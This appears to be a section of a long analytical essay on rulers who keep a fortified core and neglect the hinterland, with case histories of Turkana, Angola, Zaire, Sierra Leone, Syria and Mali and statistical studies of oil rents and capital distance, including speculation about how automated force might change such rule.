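Tullow had begun trucking crude oil from Turkana, Kenya, to the port of Mombasa when residents stopped the shipments in June 2018. On 28 June protesters blocked five trucks, complaining about jobs, contracts and insecurity, according to Cheboit's *Angry Turkana residents block five trucks transporting oil* (2018). Hundreds of people blocked the main road to demand protection from bandits, according to the Daily Nation's *Tullow's headache*. Tullow's managing director in Kenya said that essential supplies would run out within 14 days and the camp would then have to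 shut down completely, according to the trade magazine E&P. The company withdrew its staff. Its chief executive said that residents were using the trucks as a "lever" to make the national government improve security, as quoted in Wanjohi's *Tullow Stops Oil Exploration, Trucking in Kenya Due to Insecurity* (2018). Trucks began moving again in August, after a truce, and the first four carried 600 barrels, according to The EastAfrican's *Tullow resumes oil exploration, trucking* (2018).

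The protesters wanted more police in Turkana, so neglect was itself one of their grievances. People who could not storm the camp could still make that neglect expensive by blocking a road. The bargaining was still going on in February 2026, when residents and local leaders were demanding an environmental assessment before commercial extraction, as Kinyanjui (2026) reported for the Eastleigh Voice.

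A stronger fence would not answer this objection, because nobody had to breach the fence. Moving supplies and oil by a route that residents cannot block would answer part of it, which is why offshore platforms and helicopters matter so much in Ferguson's account. Automated force might answer another part, because a ruler could use armed drones where local reservists may hesitate to clear their neighbours off a road. But a ruler who fires on roadblocks is policing the hinterland, and must keep policing it along the whole route for as long as the oil moves.

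The residents' influence also depended on Kenya's elected county leaders and on Tullow's desire for local consent and the national government's goodwill. Automation alone would not change these, but a ruler who did not care about them could ignore the elders and the land claims. Turkana is therefore good evidence that a company under an elected government cannot isolate a site on land from the people around it, but weaker evidence about an autocrat with no voters to please. To answer the objection, a defender of Ferguson would need a site on land that had run for decades without deals with local leaders, despite long supply routes through hostile and neglected country, and none of these studies describes one.

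Even a well-sealed enclave can harm the people outside it. An offshore oil platform, for example, can deprive people of their living even if they cannot reach it. Reed's *Crude Existence* describes the damage that onshore and offshore oil extraction has done to the environment and to traditional livelihoods in northern Angola.

Fieldwork is the best way to find out how separation works, because statistics don't cover details such as a phone call to the ministry or an elder's stake in a contract. It is much less useful for showing how often separation lasts. Appel stayed for little more than a year. Enns and Bersaglio interviewed 134 people within about half a year, before any commercial production, and civil society organisations helped to find them. Researchers also tend to visit enclaves that are still running and will let them in. To learn what share of enclaves survive for twenty years,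 someone would have to list every enclave that was started, including those that closed before researchers could visit.

### Unable or unwilling

Observing an enclave's fence does not explain why the government did so little beyond it. One person Enns and Bersaglio interviewed said of northern Kenya, "Simply follow the railway to see what the state sees as worth developing." The two argue that the government chose to be absent from Turkana, though they add that Turkanas had long resisted being governed.

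In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), a history of upland Southeast Asia, Scott described the modern state's drive to bring every person and place under standard administration as close to hard-wired. On that view, a district is ungoverned because the state has not yet managed to reach it, and a ruler with cheap sensors and drones would use them to register and tax everyone in the country.

Slater and Kim (2015) argue in *Standoffish States* that rulers mainly want to prevent political challenges, and that administering people is only one way to do so. A ruler can also leave a district to local strongmen, set its groups against one another, terrorise opponents or drive people out. Slater and Kim call states that rely on these methods "standoffish". A state may govern this way even where it could reach people. Within walking distance of government offices in Jakarta, Cairo and Washington,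 poor residents mostly know the state through police who arrive late and leave quickly. States can also sometimes raise revenue without registering people. Colonial governments in Southeast Asia often made large sums from opium while knowing little about the people who used it.

To test the idea, Slater and Kim looked at places in armed revolt, where a ruler has the strongest reason to take full control. In British Malaya, thousands of Chinese had fled Japanese repression in the cities during the Second World War and settled as squatters along the edge of the jungle. Officials left them alone, out of what one writer called "tidakapathy", from the Malay for "never mind". When communists began an insurgency in 1948, the British at first relied on force alone. In 1950 they began moving the squatters into "New Villages" because deporting everyone was impractical. These villages were at first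 little better than prison camps. A 1949 government report had called effective administration essential and asked for schools and health facilities as well as police stations, but very little of this arrived before 1952. The assassination of Henry Gurney, the top British official, finally persuaded the government that it had to govern the squatters to defeat the rebels.

In 1946 the Philippine government sent 5,000 machine guns to local police forces controlled by rural bosses in Central Luzon. It also denied six elected left-wing candidates their seats. By 1950 the peasant rebels known as the Huks seemed able to seize the state. A new defence minister, Ramon Magsaysay, merged the constabulary with the army and disbanded the landowners' private forces. Once the revolt was under control, the state withdrew from the countryside again.

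Slater and Kim treat Burma, which never turned to administration, as the extreme case of coercion without government. In 1948 its army purged the units made up of Karens, an ethnic minority, and many of these trained soldiers joined a rebellion that captured Mandalay the next year. In the 1960s the army began a campaign called the Four Cuts to deprive rebels of food, funds, intelligence and recruits, and it emptied whole areas of people. Slater and Kim cite a secondhand estimate that four decades of these wars killed 500,000 people in the frontier regions.

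Malaya is Slater and Kim's best evidence. The colonial state had ignored the squatters but was administering them within about five years of the revolt, so its earlier absence was at least partly a choice. Burma is harder to interpret. The government was losing cities in 1949 and may have been unable to administer the hills even if it wanted to, although it later chose to build up the army and let the civil service lag. In the Philippines, provincial landowners had so much power over the central government that it is difficult to say whose wishes decided policy. A state's willingness to govern an area also depends on what governing it costs, as in the worked example. Slater and Kim accept that states sometimes behave as Scott describes, and that only much more research could show which pattern is more common.

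Of these groups, only the Malayan squatters before 1948 were neglected in the strict sense. Governments policed the others, expelled them or handed them over to local bosses. In Malaya the government provided services only after force had failed, so a ruler whose machines made force more effective might never provide them. According to a historian whom Slater and Kim quote, Burma's army drove out whole populations partly because it could not tell rebels from peaceful villagers. A ruler with good enough sensors could tell them apart and would have less reason to expel everyone. That ruler would also have much of the knowledge that Scott's officials wanted, without posting officials to the district or opening a school there.

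## Case histories of rulers who held a core and gave up the rest

Historians can trace what happened after a ruler lost most of a country, whereas researchers who visit an enclave rarely stay long enough to see it fall. Five cases since 1975 have left enough records to compare: Angola, Zaire, Sierra Leone, Syria and Mali. Zaire's ruler was the only one who gave up the countryside mainly because he had no use for it. The other four governments lost territory in war, or gave it up because they were short of soldiers, and wanted it back. These four cases are weak evidence about why a ruler would choose neglect, but better evidence about how a ruler can keep a core when someone else controls the land around it.

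### Rulers who fear their own institutions

Rulers such as Mobutu, as Debs noted, see a capable official as a possible replacement. William Reno (1998) had earlier made a similar argument about whole ministries, which have staff, budgets and people who are grateful to them. In the introduction to *Warlord Politics and African States*, he argued that some rulers of weak states therefore avoided building institutions at all, and gave up economic development where it might enrich a challenger. He called this warlord politics and gave Liberia, Sierra Leone, Zaire and Nigeria as examples. The result is an order in which an armed leader controls trade and resources for private gain, with little or no public administration.

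Such a ruler still needs income and protection, and gets both from outsiders. Foreign firms run the mines, which keeps local strongmen from controlling them. The ruler buys weapons and loyalty with the proceeds, and uses both to gain control of more resources. Foreigners may also supply his bodyguards and conduct his diplomacy. He still keeps the state's legal recognition abroad, because a recognised president can sign mining contracts and borrow money.

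The army is the hardest institution to do without, but Reno (2017), like Acemoglu and colleagues, thinks it can threaten the ruler it protects. Such fears change the worked example. Before automation, the ruler gained 15 by governing, lost 5 by policing without services and lost 10 by neglect. Suppose fear of ambitious ministers makes services 25 more expensive. Governing then loses 10, so the ruler polices. Suppose fear of a large army also adds 10 to the cost of holding the land. Governing now loses 20, policing loses 15 and neglect still loses 10, so he leaves, although the people are as productive as ever. If obedient machines replaced the army, holding the land would cost 15 again, and he would go back to policing.

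### Angola, 1975–2002

When Portugal left Angola in November 1975, three armed movements were fighting over it. The MPLA, a Marxist party, held Luanda, the capital, and became the government. It also held Cabinda, the northern province where the American company Gulf Oil pumped most of the country's oil from offshore wells. Its strongest rival, Jonas Savimbi's UNITA, retreated to the far south-east and spread from there across much of the interior.

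The government's core was the coast, the oilfields and a scattering of inland towns. The offshore oil hardly depended on the rest of the country, since ships loaded it at sea and the companies paid the government directly. Food for Luanda also arrived by ship. The inland towns were much harder to supply because UNITA mined the roads and kept the Benguela railway, the main line from the coast to the interior, shut for most of the war. When rebels besieged Kuito, in the central highlands, for much of 1993 and 1994, its people depended on supplies flown in by aircraft.

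Foreigners did much of the guarding. Cuba had about 50,000 troops in Angola by 1988, and some of them protected Gulf's installations while the United States was arming UNITA. The last Cubans left in May 1991. The following year Savimbi rejected an election result and went back to war. Within months UNITA held perhaps two-thirds of the country, including, for a time, the coastal oil base of Soyo. The government borrowed against future oil, bought weapons and hired Executive Outcomes, a South African mercenary company, to train its soldiers and fight beside them.

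The United States and South Africa, meanwhile, stopped helping Savimbi in the early 1990s. That left him dependent on Zaire, through which UNITA sold diamonds and bought arms. Angola and Zaire had long been at odds. McNulty (1999), in *The Collapse of Zaïre*, cites an account of American arms for UNITA passing through Zairean ports in 1983. In 1997 Angola helped to overthrow Zaire's ruler, and UNITA fighters tried to save him. The Angolan government then captured Savimbi's highland bases in 1999 and drove villagers into the towns so that they could not feed the rebels. Soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire that April.

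The government had held the core for more than 26 years when it conquered the rest of the country. This case is the strongest evidence that an enclave ruler can last, but the ruler could never leave the hinterland alone because an army based there kept attacking. The war killed about half a million people by common estimates. Much of the suffering came from fighting over the interior, so the death toll is weak evidence of what neglect alone would have done.

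### Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu Sese Seko took power in the Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and at first tried to build a strong central state. In 1973 he seized farms and businesses from their mostly foreign owners and gave them to loyal associates, few of whom knew how to run them. Agriculture's share of export earnings fell from 28 per cent when he took power to about 6 per cent in 1990. Low official prices worsened the decline. In 1985 the state marketing board paid farmers seven cents for a kilogram of coffee that smugglers bought for 42 cents.

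The countryside now yielded little revenue, and *Sovereignty and Personal Rule in Zaire* (Reno 1997) argues that Mobutu could safely abandon it. Clinics, schools and public works served citizens but did little to keep him in office. Social services took 17.5 per cent of government spending in 1972, 11 per cent in 1980, 2 per cent in 1990 and almost nothing in 1992. The share under the president's control rose from 28 to 95 per cent over the same twenty years by Zairean figures, although the World Bank put the 1992 share at 65 per cent. Twenty-five years after independence, vehicles could use only 15 per cent of the roads the Belgians had left.

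Mobutu tried to keep what Reno called an "archipelago of resources": copper and cobalt in Shaba province, diamonds in Kasai, and gold in the east. The mines were far apart, and nobody in power wanted the land between them. Because the roads and railways had broken down, aircraft linked the mines to the outside world, and Shaba traded more with its southern neighbours than with the rest of Zaire. Reno found that the ownership of air cargo firms showed who was allied with whom better than any official title did.

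Mobutu's guards were his weak point. The army shrank from a peak of 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 20,000 in the early 1990s, largely because he had stopped paying it. He let the remaining units support themselves. The Civil Guard, 10,000 men under General Baramoto, mined gold and diamonds, and the presidential division shipped cobalt to Zambia. Soldiers robbed civilians, who had little other contact with the state. The units watched one another jealously, which made a joint mutiny unlikely but also left Mobutu unable to command them as a single army.

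This army had failed long before 1996, and foreigners had rescued it. When exiles invaded Shaba from Angola in 1977, France flew in 1,500 Moroccan troops. The exiles returned the next year and took the mining town of Kolwezi, and 700 French and 1,700 Belgian paratroopers went to drive them out. McNulty argues that Mobutu resisted easy reforms because he assumed such help would always come.

Mobutu's last enemies came from the far east of the country. After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, the defeated Rwandan army and militias settled in camps in eastern Zaire, with Mobutu's consent, and attacked Rwanda from there. In October 1996 Rwanda responded by arming and leading a rebellion among Zaireans of Rwandan descent, whom Mobutu's allies had been persecuting. Laurent Kabila, a veteran opponent of Mobutu, became its leader. The rebels learned that if they surrounded a town, left one road open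 and announced that the town had fallen, the garrison would loot it and run. The United States declined to intervene, and France, discredited by its support for the old Rwandan regime, could find no partners. Kabila's forces took Kinshasa, the capital, on 17 May 1997.

The investors changed sides even sooner. In April 1997, while Mobutu was still in office, the mining company American Mineral Fields signed a billion-dollar deal with Kabila and lent a jet to carry his associates. A ruler who holds mines with the help of foreign firms can expect their support only as long as he looks likely to keep the mines.

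Reno explains how Mobutu set his followers against one another to survive for years after his state had stopped working. McNulty maintains that the state did not simply collapse from within, and that it took a coalition of neighbours to topple it once its protectors had stood aside. The two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. Mobutu's army would not fight the invaders in either 1977 or 1997, and the outcomes differed because paratroopers and airlifts arrived only the first time.

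### Sierra Leone, 1995–1997

Sierra Leone's war began in March 1991, when fewer than 100 fighters of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) crossed the border from Liberia. The army had been largely ceremonial, and its wages and rice rations were dwindling. Soldiers at the front found they could mine diamonds and rob civilians, and people began to speak of "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night. *Sierra Leone: From Cease-Fire to Lasting Peace?* reports that the rebels pushed into Kono, the main diamond district, and ambushed traffic on the main roads. By early 1995 they were close to Freetown, the capital, and had shut the mines that earned most of the government's foreign currency. In *Fighting for diamonds*, Douglas puts their number at three to four thousand, with a hard core of only five or six hundred.

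The military government, under Captain Valentine Strasser, contracted Executive Outcomes to supply 150 to 200 fully equipped soldiers with helicopters for $2 million a month. The first fifty arrived in May 1995. Together with army companies they had hurriedly trained, they broke the siege of Freetown in ten days. The operation to retake Kono began in June and took a few more days. By Douglas's dates, most of the contracted men had not yet reached the country. *SA mercenaries conquer Africa* (O'Loughlin, 1995), a press report from that August, also dates the recapture of Kono to the weeks after the company arrived.

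Good intelligence and helicopters made the small force more effective. The mercenaries located rebel camps by intercepting radio traffic, pinned the rebels down with mortars and helicopter fire, and landed troops to finish the attack. Their allies the Kamajors, a militia of two to three thousand drawn from guilds of traditional hunters, knew the forest and reported where the rebels were. This help from people in the hinterland is easy to miss in accounts that credit the victory to a couple of hundred foreigners.

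Douglas writes that the government's soldiers could assault a position but nobody trusted them to occupy it, so Executive Outcomes guarded the captured mining areas and later handed them to an affiliated company, LifeGuard. The war continued outside these areas. Executive Outcomes attacked rebel bases again in 1996, and in November the RUF signed a peace agreement that required foreign forces to leave.

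The government was also running out of money. It had planned to put half of its tax revenue from a titanium mine towards the bill, but the mine did not reopen. Even all of that revenue would have been only $15 million a year, and the contract cost $24 million. *Sierra Leone's Faustian bargain* (Pech and Hassan, 1997) reports a later bill of about $1.7 million a month for some 115 soldiers, or nearly $15,000 each. (The Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups* cites an earlier strength of 250.) The International Monetary Fund refused to finance it. Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, who had been elected president in 1996, let the company go, and its men left on 3 February 1997 (Fofana, 1997, *SIERRA LEONE-POLITICS*). Many people in Kono were sorry to see the mercenaries leave, because they credited them with keeping the district calm.

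Sixteen weeks later, on 25 May, junior officers overthrew Kabbah. They then allied with the RUF, according to a US Department of Justice paper. Executive Outcomes had offered Kabbah a force of about 500 men and two intelligence officers at army headquarters to warn him of plots, but he had not replied.

The mercenaries' departure may have caused the coup, though the company had an interest in saying so. The timing fits, and the mercenaries had kept an eye on plotters at army headquarters. But Kabbah also had Nigerian troops in Freetown, who failed to prevent the coup, and nobody can know whether 115 South Africans would have done better. The case does show that a very small force with better equipment can take and hold a diamond field without making the government safe from its own army. After the coup, the sites that Kabbah's government had paid to recover were still held, and most of his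 ministers took refuge in compounds guarded by LifeGuard.

### "Useful Syria", 2015–2024

By 2015 the Syrian government had been fighting rebels for four years, and its army had lost perhaps half its men to death, desertion and draft evasion. That July President Bashar al-Assad said publicly that the army was short of soldiers and had to give up some areas to hold more important ones. People called the part he meant to keep "useful Syria". It ran from Damascus north through Homs and Hama and west to the Mediterranean ports. It covered a small part of the country's land but held more than half of the people still living in Syria.

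The phrase "useful Syria" echoes Lyautey's "useful Morocco", and Assad's policy resembled Lyautey's. Assad kept the districts that had people, ports and roads, and he went on governing them, if badly. Most of the oil was in the east, which he lost first to the Islamic State and later to American-backed, Kurdish-led forces. His core therefore could not pay for itself. Iran sent oil on credit, Russia sent wheat, and the trade in captagon, an illegal stimulant, brought in cash.

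Foreigners again supplied much of the force. The Lebanese movement Hezbollah and militias organised by Iran fought on the ground, and Russian aircraft joined them in September 2015. With their help, Assad stopped retreating and retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016, then the suburbs of Damascus and most of the south in 2018. By 2020 his side held about two-thirds of the country. So Assad settled for the core only until he had the means to conquer more, which took about a year.

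One of the places Bashar al-Assad did not retake was Idlib, in north-west Syria. Russia and Turkey agreed on a ceasefire there in March 2020, backed by Turkish troops. An Islamist group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, ran most of the province, collected taxes, set up a civil administration and trained an army. The government no longer controlled what happened in Idlib, but it had not strictly neglected the province, since government and Russian forces kept bombing it.

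On 27 November 2024 this army attacked towards Aleppo and took the city in about three days. It reached Hama on 5 December. Government soldiers, many earning the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, took off their uniforms and went home, and about 2,000 crossed into Iraq. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but it came too late to matter. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine and helped only with air strikes. Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership that autumn, and Iran began to withdraw its own people. Rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia.

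The Syrian army had also been close to failure in 2015, and the government survived for nine more years because foreign forces intervened. Without such help in 2024, it fell in twelve days. Few outsiders had expected the collapse. The Arab League had readmitted Assad's government in 2023, largely because its members thought he had won.

### Mali under blockade, 2025–2026

Mali has no coast, and 95 per cent of its fuel comes by road from ports in neighbouring countries. On 3 September 2025 JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda that controls or contests much of the countryside, declared a fuel blockade. Its fighters concentrated on the highway from Senegal through the town of Kayes to Bamako, the capital. In the first months the investigative group Bellingcat documented at least 130 destroyed tankers, as Hassane Sissoko recounts in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Drivers queued for hours, schools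 closed and the authorities rationed fuel.

The military government did not choose this position, and still claims the whole country. Bamako nonetheless shows what happens when a ruler holds a core and an enemy can reach its supply routes. Since November 2025 soldiers have escorted tankers to the city, at first 200 to 300 a week, according to an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies on allAfrica (2026). Africa Corps, a Russian state force, rides with the convoys, and Turkish-made drones watch over them. Sissoko cites an estimate of about a thousand Russians in the country, whom Mali pays partly in mining concessions and gold-refining deals. (The same article repeats petrol prices of $25 and $130 a litre, which are not credible, so its other second-hand figures need some caution.)

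Pressure eased early in 2026. Le Monde reported in March that the government had freed prisoners in exchange for a truce, but the army denied that it had ever negotiated. The pressure returned on 25 April, when JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a northern separatist movement, attacked Bamako, the nearby garrison town of Kati, and Mopti, Sévaré and Gao. They killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The authorities arrested serving soldiers among the suspects, which suggests that the attackers may have had inside help. On 30 April JNIM blockaded the western roads into the capital.

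The government responded with larger convoys. In the last week of June, soldiers escorted 940 civilian trucks from Kayes to Bamako without serious incident, according to Alwihda Info's *Mali : 940 camions escortés par les FAMa entre Kayes et Bamako* (2026). More than 900 tankers arrived on 30 August. Five convoys brought 3,796 tankers in September, and two more brought 643 and 957 in early October, according to trade ministry figures in Kossonou's *Mali : afflux massif de près de 5 400 camions-citernes à Bamako*. The September figure is three to four times the earlier weekly rate.

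By then the long queues in Bamako had gone, and power cuts had shortened from about fifteen hours a day to brief interruptions. The rest of the country got much less fuel and electricity. Radio France Internationale reported in September, on allAfrica, that Mopti had five hours of electricity a day, that people in Bandiagara could buy fuel only on the black market and that Koro and Bankass had been almost continuously without power for months. Convoys need armoured vehicles, fuel of their own and many soldiers, so an army can protect only a few roads at once, and in practice its choice of roads determines which towns are supplied.

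Garrisons outside the capital were in more danger. In July, JNIM and the separatists attacked a column of about sixty vehicles carrying Malian soldiers and Russians to relieve the northern camp of Anéfis, allAfrica reported. Days later, jihadists ambushed a large supply convoy about 350 kilometres from Bamako and destroyed some of its trucks, according to a second allAfrica report.

The blockades were still spreading at the end of November 2026. After giving the people of Tonka, near Timbuktu, an ultimatum, JNIM began to cut the town off over the weekend of 28 and 29 November. The Sunday market could not take place, and gunmen fired on the army detachment there, according to allAfrica. Fifteen months after the first blockade, JNIM had not taken Bamako and the army had not reopened the roads to ordinary traffic.

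### What brought the cores down

| Case | What the ruler held | Main guards | Supplies | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Coast, offshore oil, inland towns | Cubans until 1991, then the army and mercenaries | By sea; by air to besieged towns | More than 26 years | Government conquered the interior in 2002 |
| Zaire | Capital and scattered mines | Unpaid army units that lived by mining and theft | By air and across borders | About 20 years of gradual withdrawal | Rebels and neighbouring states took the capital in 1997 |
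| Sierra Leone | Freetown and the diamond fields | Executive Outcomes, later LifeGuard | Partly by helicopter | About 20 months under contract | Army coup 16 weeks after the mercenaries left |
| Syria | Damascus, Homs, Hama and the coast; later two-thirds of the country | Army, Hezbollah, Iranian-led militias, Russian aircraft | Iranian oil, Russian wheat | Nine years from the 2015 retreat | Rebels from Idlib took Damascus in December 2024 |
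| Mali | Bamako and other garrison towns | Army, Russians and drones | Escorted road convoys | Fifteen months under blockade so far | Unresolved |

Guards who deserted or turned on the ruler did the most direct damage. Soldiers ran away in Zaire and Syria, and in Sierra Leone they seized the government. In all three countries they had been paid little or nothing, and many had lived by theft. Automated force would help with this problem more than with any other, because a drone needs no wages and does not flee when the next town falls. But Executive Outcomes did not desert either, and it still left because of the peace agreement and the unpaid bill. A foreign company that repaired a ruler's drones could leave for the same reasons.

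No government in these cases fell to a blockade alone, and Bamako has survived one for over a year. Cutting supply routes did weaken the government in Sierra Leone, but that government also lost the mines that provided its income. Blockades make the core harder to hold. Mali has to send an armed column whenever it needs fuel, which gives JNIM a target. Angola's government avoided most of this because its oil, revenue and food all moved by sea. Access to the sea may help an enclave ruler more than a better fence would, although the evidence for this is one long-lived example.

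Every one of these rulers faced rivals who had armed themselves on land outside the core. The RUF took four years to get from the Liberian border to the edge of Freetown, and the government in Idlib had run its territory for about seven years when its army marched on Damascus. Foreign states usually sped up the process. Liberia's Charles Taylor armed the RUF, the United States and South Africa armed UNITA, Rwanda led Kabila's army, and Turkish troops shielded Idlib. The damage a neglected district can do therefore depends heavily on who lives across the border, and a ruler who judges it by the poverty of the district's inhabitants may greatly underestimate it.

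When their armies failed, the regimes in Zaire and Syria each survived one crisis because foreigners rescued them, then fell in the next such crisis because nobody did. Angola's government survived the departure of 50,000 Cuban troops because it had oil to pay for replacements and its own soldiers kept fighting. These cases suggest that a core can withstand the loss of its patron or the failure of its guards, but not both. Five cases are too few to prove this. They are also too few to separate the two causes, because patrons tend to leave rulers whose soldiers are deserting, and soldiers desert when they see the patrons leave.

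### Cores that nobody writes about

Four of these five countries are famous for a collapse or a long civil war. The fighting drew journalists, then scholars. A ruler who keeps a few oilfields, neglects most of the country and dies of natural causes attracts far less attention. Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979 and survived several coup plots, would not appear on a list of dramatic falls.

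Histories that cover only the rulers who fell can make this kind of rule look much less durable than it is. Suppose twenty rulers each hold a core, and each has a 3 per cent chance of losing it in any year. After twenty years, about nine will have fallen and eleven will still be in place. If historians write only about the nine, a reader will conclude that such rule always fails, even though more than half of the rulers lasted two decades.

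Hindsight also distorts explanations of why rulers fell. After a collapse, people notice the unpaid soldiers and the absent patron. But Mobutu stayed in power for years while his soldiers went unpaid, and a study written in 1995 could have used the same facts to explain his survival. To judge how dangerous unpaid soldiers are, we would need to know how many rulers had them and did not fall.

As with company enclaves, a fairer test would need a complete list of cases. For example, researchers could take every government that provided almost no services over more than half its territory in 1990 and follow each for thirty years, counting the rulers who went back to governing as well as those who fell and those who stayed.

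## Statistical comparisons of neglected and governed places

Economists and political scientists have compared many places rather than rely on a handful of case histories. The main difficulty is that rulers tend to neglect poor, remote or rebellious districts, where people might have fared badly under any government. Most of these researchers therefore look for a change that affected some places and not others, such as a revolt, a jump in a world price or the relocation of a capital.

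### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person in natural resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each of them one autocrat then held power for decades. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, contrast their records on child survival. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. At Oman's rate, about 100 more of every 1,000 children born in Equatorial Guinea in 2010 would have survived. (If one figure really covers all young children and the other only infants, the true gap is wider.)

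The two countries are an imperfect match. Equatorial Guinea started with a much higher rate, which fell by 154 per 1,000, slightly more than Oman's did, but Oman's fell by 94 per cent and Equatorial Guinea's by only 59 per cent. Oman was also earning money from oil by the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s, so Oman had far longer to spend its oil money.

Eibl and Hertog agree with the formal models that an unthreatened ruler with oil will probably keep the money. They argue that this changes when an organised movement with mass support tries to seize the central government. The ruler then has a reason to win people over with schools and clinics, and can pay for them without cutting the army. A ruler without oil has the same reason but less money. Separatists are harder to buy off because they want their own state, and a ruler may withdraw services to punish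 them. A ruler can answer a plot among insiders by paying a few people. On this reasoning, the coup plots against President Obiang gave him no reason to build clinics across Equatorial Guinea, although Eibl and Hertog do not examine his politics in detail.

The evidence on Oman comes largely from British diplomatic records. Sultan Said spent little of the new oil revenue on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people. A revolt that had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 became openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to take the whole country. A second group then started organising discontented young people elsewhere in Oman. After that group attacked the army, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father in July 1970 with British backing.

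Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Defence spending also grew, and was still 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. The rebels had lost by 1976.

The revolt worked because Said's son and a foreign power concluded that he had to go and were able to remove him, not because it persuaded him to spend more. Guards that obeyed only Said would have made removing him much harder.

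### Threats from below in other oil states

To test whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used experts' ratings to identify anti-system movements around the world that posed a substantial threat to the regime. They classed a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents. For each country with such a movement, they estimated how schooling and health would have developed without it. They based the estimate on a combination of countries that had no such movement, weighted to match the threatened country's record before the threat appeared. The effect is the average gap between the actual record and the estimate over the 15 years after the threat appeared.

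In oil-rich countries where a movement sought to take over the centre, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than expected, and primary enrolment was almost 10 points higher. Access to health care and education also became more equal, by 0.25 and 0.22 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 4. Oil-poor countries with similar movements had no gain in secondary enrolment or health, and their primary enrolment was about 6 points lower than expected. Repression increased in all these countries, so the oil-rich rulers were expanding schooling as well as using force, as Qaboos did.

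The 15-point figure rests on only nine countries, and the other results for oil-rich states facing such movements rest on between seven and sixteen. Eibl and Hertog also ran a second test, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with oil income. For a country with Oman's rents, it implies a gain of about 8 points in secondary enrolment, roughly half the 15-point figure. It implies a gain of about 9 points when the threat comes from separatists, although separatist threats are supposed to have no such effect. The two kinds of threat differ much more clearly in health, where the second test implies that access becomes more equal by about 0.8 points after a movement to take the centre and hardly changes after a separatist one. The evidence that threats lead to better services is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kinds of threat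 do so.

Revolts are not random either, and may be more likely where people already expect more from the state. Eibl and Hertog reduce this problem by matching earlier trends, but cannot remove it. Their result holds for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for a small mixed group of religious and fascist ones, so an oil ruler facing jihadists like those around Bamako might not respond by building schools. The result also disappears when they replace oil with other mineral rents or foreign aid, though these sums are much smaller, which makes any effect harder to detect. The result might therefore not apply to a ruler who lives on copper and computing, though such a ruler might have enough money to behave like an oil ruler.

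Eibl and Hertog's results show that a threat can lead to more services, but they did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. In Oman the left-wing movements had almost vanished by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog expect such programmes to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. To neglect a country that already had schools and clinics, a ruler who acquired automated force would have to take them away, which is riskier than never building them. That risk would matter less if the ruler no longer feared those opponents.

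### Distance from the capital

The threat a crowd poses to a ruler depends on where it gathers. Juscelino Kubitschek, who moved Brazil's capital from Rio de Janeiro to the newly built Brasília in 1960, said that a tram strike in Rio could bring down a president. In 2005, Myanmar's rulers moved from Yangon, a city of about four million, to a fortified compound at Naypyidaw, which they planned without mobile phone coverage. *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance* (Campante, Do and Guimaraes, 2015) lists seventeen permanent moves of capitals since the First World War, most of them to much smaller cities. It argues that rulers can take more from people who live too far away to overthrow them.

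To test this, they divided the world's land into squares half a degree across, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and compared squares within the same country. They allowed for differences in population, income, terrain and travel time to the nearest city. In relatively undemocratic countries, a square half as far from the capital was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in a civil conflict in a given year, against an average of 13 per cent. Separatist wars, wars between states and conflicts in more democratic countries did not follow this pattern. More conflict near the capital is the opposite of what one would expect if rebels simply fought where the state was weakest.

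They then looked at squares whose distance from the capital had changed because the government moved or a border shifted. New conflicts became more likely, and more dangerous to the regime, when the capital came closer. By these estimates, halving the distance made a new conflict over the government about 22 percentage points more likely to be followed by a change of regime within five years.

The conflict data are crude because they count every square inside a circle around the recorded battles as a conflict area, and they probably miss some battles in remote places. The results on moved capitals and borders depend on a small group of countries, many of them formerly part of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia. A regime already close to falling may also attract fighting near the capital, rather than falling because of it. Campante and colleagues therefore decline to call their estimates causal.

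If the pattern is real, distance gives an enclave ruler some protection and less reason to buy off people in remote areas. But Mobutu and Assad both fell to rebels who had started far from the capital. A ruler with several enclaves also has more places worth attacking, and more people live near one of them.

Campante and colleagues also compared the quality of government across countries, using a World Bank index that covers corruption, accountability and the rule of law. They measured a capital's isolation by how far the population lives from it, adjusted for the size of the country. Among 36 autocracies, those with capitals one standard deviation more isolated tended to score about 0.3 standard deviations lower on quality of government. Khartoum is more isolated than Nairobi by roughly one standard deviation, which would account for about 40 per cent of the gap in governance between Kenya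 and Sudan. Established democracies showed no such link.

Bad rulers may choose isolated capitals, and the researchers' model predicts that isolation and bad government influence each other. The index also provides little information about clinics or schools. The researchers found no connection between a capital's isolation and how quickly post offices returned misaddressed letters, a simple test of administrative competence. That fits their view that rulers in isolated capitals govern badly because they can, rather than because their officials are incapable. Regimes with isolated capitals were not measurably less stable. In the AEA's *Violent protests and distant leaders* (2019), Campante suggests that Brasília may even have helped make Brazil more stable.

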